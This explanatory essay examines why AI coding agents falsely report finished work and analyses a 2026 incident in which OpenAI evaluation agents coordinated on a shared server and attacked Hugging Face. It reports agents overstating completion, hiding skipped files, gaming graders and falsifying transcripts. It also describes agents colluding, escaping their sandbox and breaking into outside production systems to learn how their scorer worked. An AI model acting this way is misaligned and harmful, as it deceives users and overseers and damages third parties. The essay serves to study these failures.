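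Greenblatt is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the grading in their current training tasks. Some tasks might still reward apparent success in ways that carry over to ordinary use.

### Ability, length penalties, context and workload

Limited ability probably explains some of these cases. One agent built a dataset in which the questions revealed an intermediate step of the answer. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without comment, and noticed the flaw only when asked whether there were any issues. It may not have looked for problems before then. Limited ability is a weaker explanation when the agent has already seen the failure. Another agent ran a script to set up new machines, received error messages, and told Greenblatt that the job was done.

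*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with them. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol described the output of its final program, although it had never run that version. Agents that merely lost track of their work should sometimes report too little success as well as too much, so the pattern is evidence against random confusion. It is weaker evidence against poor judgment, because an overconfident agent would also report too much success.

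A length penalty would teach an agent to stop early, but on its own it gives the agent no reason to hide what it left out. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives two other reasons a model might do poorly on work that is hard to check. Training may have given it too little feedback to learn to do such work well, or it may not try hard. These reasons don't involve a wish to look good, but they also don't explain why an agent would write a misleading report.

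A more specific possible explanation is that agents stop early to avoid running out of context. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and agents that exceeded this limit in training may have failed the task. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before filling its 200,000-token window, but Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. The limit may contribute to early stopping, but it can't fully explain it.

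Greenblatt's workload was also unusual because it included very hard tasks and long runs without supervision. Greenblatt expected much less trouble in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Task difficulty does seem to matter, since METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest evaluation tasks (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*).

False reports are common in everyday work too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions with real developers and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. It also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69 percent of these overstated what the agent had achieved. Some were mistakes that an agent trying to complete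 the task could make. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong repository. When the user objected, it found the error and delivered the changes. So the errors in that 37 percent of reports need not all come from a wish to look successful.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports similar behavior at Anthropic, where a review of 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5 described an agent that skipped checks requiring almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

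### Claude and GPT models

Some people told Greenblatt that overselling was milder in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, although Codex was also less competent at loosely specified work. Greenblatt guessed that Opus had trained more on tasks that are hard to grade, which made it better at them but more likely to game them. One commenter who had used both companies' models heavily found Claude much worse overall, but found that GPT models varied a lot from one release to the next.

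A later benchmark allows a more careful comparison. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. All the files fit into the models' context windows, so lack of room can't explain a skipped file. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

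Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, they either claimed the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap. The last three columns below give shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Opened every file | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
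| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |

Overall, the Claude models misled the user in 73 percent of their incomplete reviews, and the GPT models did so in 94 percent. The Claude models made explicit false claims more often (65 percent against 48), while the GPT models more often omitted the unfinished work from their reports. Which company's models look worse therefore depends on whether omission counts as overselling. The benchmark doesn't contradict the impressions from April, which concerned older models and different work. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results less favorable to Anthropic.

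Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Telling agents to delegate parts of the work to helper agents led them to open every file more often. But when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose that in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

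Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce agents that oversell unfinished work. Graders may have rewarded convincing reports because they couldn't see whether the agent had done the work. Or the overselling could be goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun. In that case, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so even an accurate grader had no false reports to penalize.

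### Newer models and the forecast

Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 percent chance that it would be almost entirely gone. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for the newer models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus. Greenblatt thought similar behavior was very likely to persist in work where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer.

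The year ends in April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Anthropic's June system card reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6 percent of tests, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and it more often followed instructions in system prompts to assert minor falsehoods.

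Yet Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 100 file reviews, a far higher rate than its 4.6 percent in Anthropic's coding test. After OpenAI's o3 made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still rarely admitted that a review was incomplete. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible evidently doesn't ensure that it will admit to leaving a tedious task unfinished.

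*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions of ordinary use and found that problems per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems that remained. Inaccurate self-reports therefore declined more slowly than the other problems, if they declined at all.

These results support the limited conclusion that a model may act like a task-completer only when something checks completion. Whether anyone checks may matter more than how hard checking is. A script with access to the transcript can easily count the files an agent opened, but a user who reads only the final report can't. A direct test would give agents the same review twice and tell them in one of the runs that a script will count the files they open. A task-completer should open as many files without the notice as with it.

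## The Hugging Face attack and what the agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions allowed only the named weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks, 30 to 40 percent according to ExploitGym's creators, were accidentally impossible because the weakness was too slight to give access to the flag.

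OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems between July 11 and 13. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

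*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) contradicts early accounts, which assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. It draws on about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, which METR and Redwood Research obtained. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, one agent had proposed a way to work out the flag for any task, and a few hours later another confirmed that it worked.

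The agents already knew how to produce flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would search their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting those flags. Instead they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked, to replace their programs with versions they could exploit, and to falsify the record of their actions. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, hoping to find information there about how the scorer judged earlier attempts.

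### The agents' stated reasons

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
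| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two reasons, so the counts don't show which mattered more. The analysis also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60 percent it was understanding the scorer or getting its source code, and for about 30 percent it was finding solutions or records of other attempts. These two motives also overlap, since the record of an earlier attempt might show how the scorer had judged it.

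Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find something new in other agents' hidden logs, even if all those agents' attempts had failed. Of the 533 agents active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, produced the classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The sample also came from a single hour, when an opening into Hugging Face already existed and joining the attack was easy, so it is weaker evidence about the agents that had started the search.

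Falsified records are a smaller problem for determining the agents' motives. The agents disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but these were small, obvious tests, and the investigators found no agent planning to alter its written reasoning. It is harder to say whether that reasoning reveals the agents' motives, as with any model's account of itself. But the agents' actions matched it here, since they spent days on projects that made sense only if they believed a strict scorer existed.

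### Finishing the task or passing the scorer

An agent with a terminal task goal might have understood its assignment as exploiting the program through the named weakness. If that was impossible, it could keep trying or report the problem. Some agents did begin this way. In the first hours, most activity on the board concerned valid solutions, and the agent that founded the board first asked the others for ideas about its task. But by July 10, most messages were about ways to deceive the scorer. An agent that wanted to accomplish the original task would have no reason to exploit a substitute program that the agents had made easier to exploit, because doing so would not accomplish that task.

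The agents do not seem to have taken their task to be producing the correct flag by any route, which would resemble the looser readings of "make the failing test pass". They warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, because they thought the scorer would disqualify anyone who had seen it too early. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned". An agent that simply wanted the flag would have had no reason to avoid seeing it, and would have submitted it within hours and stopped.

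A reward-seeker has a reason to avoid the flag, study the scorer and falsify its transcript. The agents already had the answer but thought it would not earn a pass. They were mistaken about the scorer, and this strengthens the case for reward-seeking because their behavior followed the scorer they imagined rather than the real one. Højmark and colleagues deliberately created a similar gap between belief and reality when they trained copies of o3 to hold opposite beliefs about their grader. The July incident has no comparison group that believed the scorer was lenient, so it can't show how much of the behavior came from the belief.

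The agents aimed their deception mainly at the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that agents tried to avoid detection by people, such as giving a malicious code change an innocent description. This fits an interest in the score better than a general wish to look good. But the agents may have targeted the scorer just because the paper they had read described an automated check. Cotra thinks they would probably have tried to fool human reviewers if the paper had described those instead.

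The investigators looked for agents that thought the cheating or the attack was an intended part of the task and found none, so misunderstanding the assignment explains little of this behavior. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agents did have some limits. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher about a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

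One could still argue, as with o3, that the agents took their task to be getting a pass. According to the instructions, other approaches would fail, so passing was part of the assignment. An agent can understand its task this way and still know that its methods are forbidden. But then the task goal includes the score, and in ExploitGym it predicts nearly the same behavior as reward-seeking, so we can't tell the two apart from the transcripts. The transcripts are still evidence against a task goal in the more useful sense, in which the agent wants the assigned work done whether or not anyone credits it.

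The agents expected their grader to care a great deal about how they got the flag, which is why they put so much work into faking a legitimate route. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model* offers a related but not quite accurate reading, in which the agents seem certain that the grader cares only about whether they achieve the goal.

### What training had rewarded

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluations. In the section on alignment, it calls the behavior reward hacking and says that the agents looked for solutions online instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for answers, and less on their interest in the scorer, than METR and Redwood do in their investigation, although it also found agents trying to mislead the evaluator. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*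 points out that the technical report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, which makes OpenAI's account hard to check.

The report is more informative about training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was again rewarded.

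These two rewards would have taught different things. Copying the library did not accomplish the intended exercise, so the reward favored an agent that cared about the grader, or about a matching result, over one that wanted to do the work. The post, however, ended up with the time the user had asked for, so the grader was right that the agent had met the request, and the reward strengthened a task goal as much as a wish for reward. It also taught the agent that breaking out of its environment is an acceptable way to finish. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of unauthorized probing had become more common as training went on.

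Persistence gave the agents more time to do such things. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, likewise argues that very persistent models seem more likely to hack. This doesn't require any change in what the agents want. Suppose an agent that is stuck has a 1 percent chance in each hour of trying something forbidden. The chance that it does so at least once in h hours is

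1 − (1 − 0.01)^h

which is about 4 percent after 4 hours and 63 percent after 100. Persistence training may also have changed the agents' goals, by making them less willing to accept failure, but the rise in participation is not evidence of that.

The effect of impossible tasks is clearer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that liked hacking for its own sake should have come from both groups of tasks. Agents that could pass honestly had little reason to look for another way, whether they cared about the task or the score.

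Cotra, a METR researcher, discusses the causes in more detail in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*. The investigation found no particular evidence that the subject of hacking had made the agents misbehave, and an agent in training had behaved similarly in May when it couldn't reach a protein database file it needed. That agent left a note on the software server asking others to upload the file. Cotra wanted to rerun the test with other kinds of impossible task, but OpenAI had withdrawn the main model.

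Scott Alexander had proposed a broader account in July, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He argues that training agents on tasks gives them goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that brought success before, and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general. His example of a repeated action is GPT-5.1 silently using a calculator to add 1 and 1 in about 5 percent of unrelated conversations, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

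Alexander wrote before the transcripts came out and assumed that the agents were after an answer key. That assumption needs revising, because "success" for these agents evidently meant a pass from the scorer. The rest of the account has held up well. Agents had learned during training to leave messages for one another on shared systems, and OpenAI says that training reinforced this, which may be why they reacted to the board with such excitement. Two-thirds of the sampled agents wanted infrastructure or credentials, often with no specific use in mind. This last finding doesn't show which goal the agents had, because better access helps an agent that wants a finished task as much as one that wants a high score.

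It may seem odd that agents would pursue a score in an evaluation, when only training changes their weights. Cotra answers that a model that tried hard only in training would be useless afterward, so its developers would start again until they had one that kept trying. This explains why the effort carried over from training to evaluation, but not why the agents aimed at the score, because a model that had learned to value finished work would also keep trying after training.

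### Agents that gave up their own runs

An agent often risked its own run by experimenting on the scorer or on the agents' programs. For instance, an agent could set a trap that reported on the scorer, but it had to submit its work to trigger the trap, which ended its run. Only the other agents could use what it learned. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, usually agents with little of their computing budget left.

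One recruit, which called itself EARLY[big], still had a very large budget. It worried that stopping would forfeit its chance, but it believed it was poisoned and then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to disable the program it was supposed to exploit, then tried to put this off for two hours. A coordinator told this agent that it was poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. The agent appears to have gone ahead, after reasoning about fairness and the value of the result to the group. The scorer never checked for poisoning, so both agents had more to lose than they believed.

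Neither a task-completer concerned with its own assignment nor a reward-seeker concerned with its own score has a reason to do this. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* makes the same point about reward hacking, which fails if the agent gets no reward. But a run that seems lost changes the calculation. Let p be an agent's chance of passing if it carries on, n the number of other agents that could use the result, δ the amount by which the result raises each one's chance, and w the value it places on another agent's pass compared with its own. Giving up the run is worthwhile if

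w · n · δ > p

Suppose the result would raise the chances of 300 agents by 2 percentage points each, so that n · δ = 6. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing would volunteer only if it valued another agent's pass at more than about 8 percent of its own. With a 1 percent chance of passing, it would volunteer if it valued another's pass at more than about 0.17 percent of its own. Sacrifices by agents that thought they were poisoned are therefore evidence of some concern for others, but not of much. An agent that placed no value on others' passes (w = 0) would never prefer to give up a run that still had any chance.

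Agent 49903, which had thought of the traps, backed out of a more ambitious method shortly before submitting. It estimated that the new method would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and had perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of spoiling its run. If hundreds of agents could have used the result, an agent that valued their success as much as its own should probably have taken the risk. Cotra describes the agents' altruism as real but not absolute, with agents accepting a loss when the benefit to the others was large.

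Training in teamwork is a likely source of this concern. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool, and believes that the improvised message boards grew out of that training. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that cooperative training can teach agents to give up their own reward for a larger gain to the group. If a team shares one reward, training reinforces an agent's sacrifice whenever the team gains from it, as it would any other useful action. But models can be trained to delegate without a shared reward, so this explanation of how the research model learned to help is still a guess. The agents may also have cooperated because they were dealing with copies of themselves. *Liquid intelligence* doesn't rule this out but considers the evidence for it weak.

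Cotra's reading fits the facts best. The agents spent most of their effort on getting the scorer to accept them, and a weaker, separately learned inclination to help their peers accounts for the sacrifices. Alexander's point about repeated actions is also useful, because many agents joined the attack so quickly, and with so little idea of what it would bring, that habit explains their choice better than a plan does. The coordinator's appeal to the recruit shows how closely the two motives worked together. The coordinator asked the recruit to make a sacrifice for the group, and supported the request by pointing out that the recruit's own score was already lost.

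Giving agents full marks for honestly reporting failure would separate reward-seekers from task-completers when a task is unfinished. It could also have tested whether the agents cared about one another, since an agent that mainly wanted to help its peers might have stayed on the board after its own pass was safe. None of the agents in July could get full marks by reporting failure.
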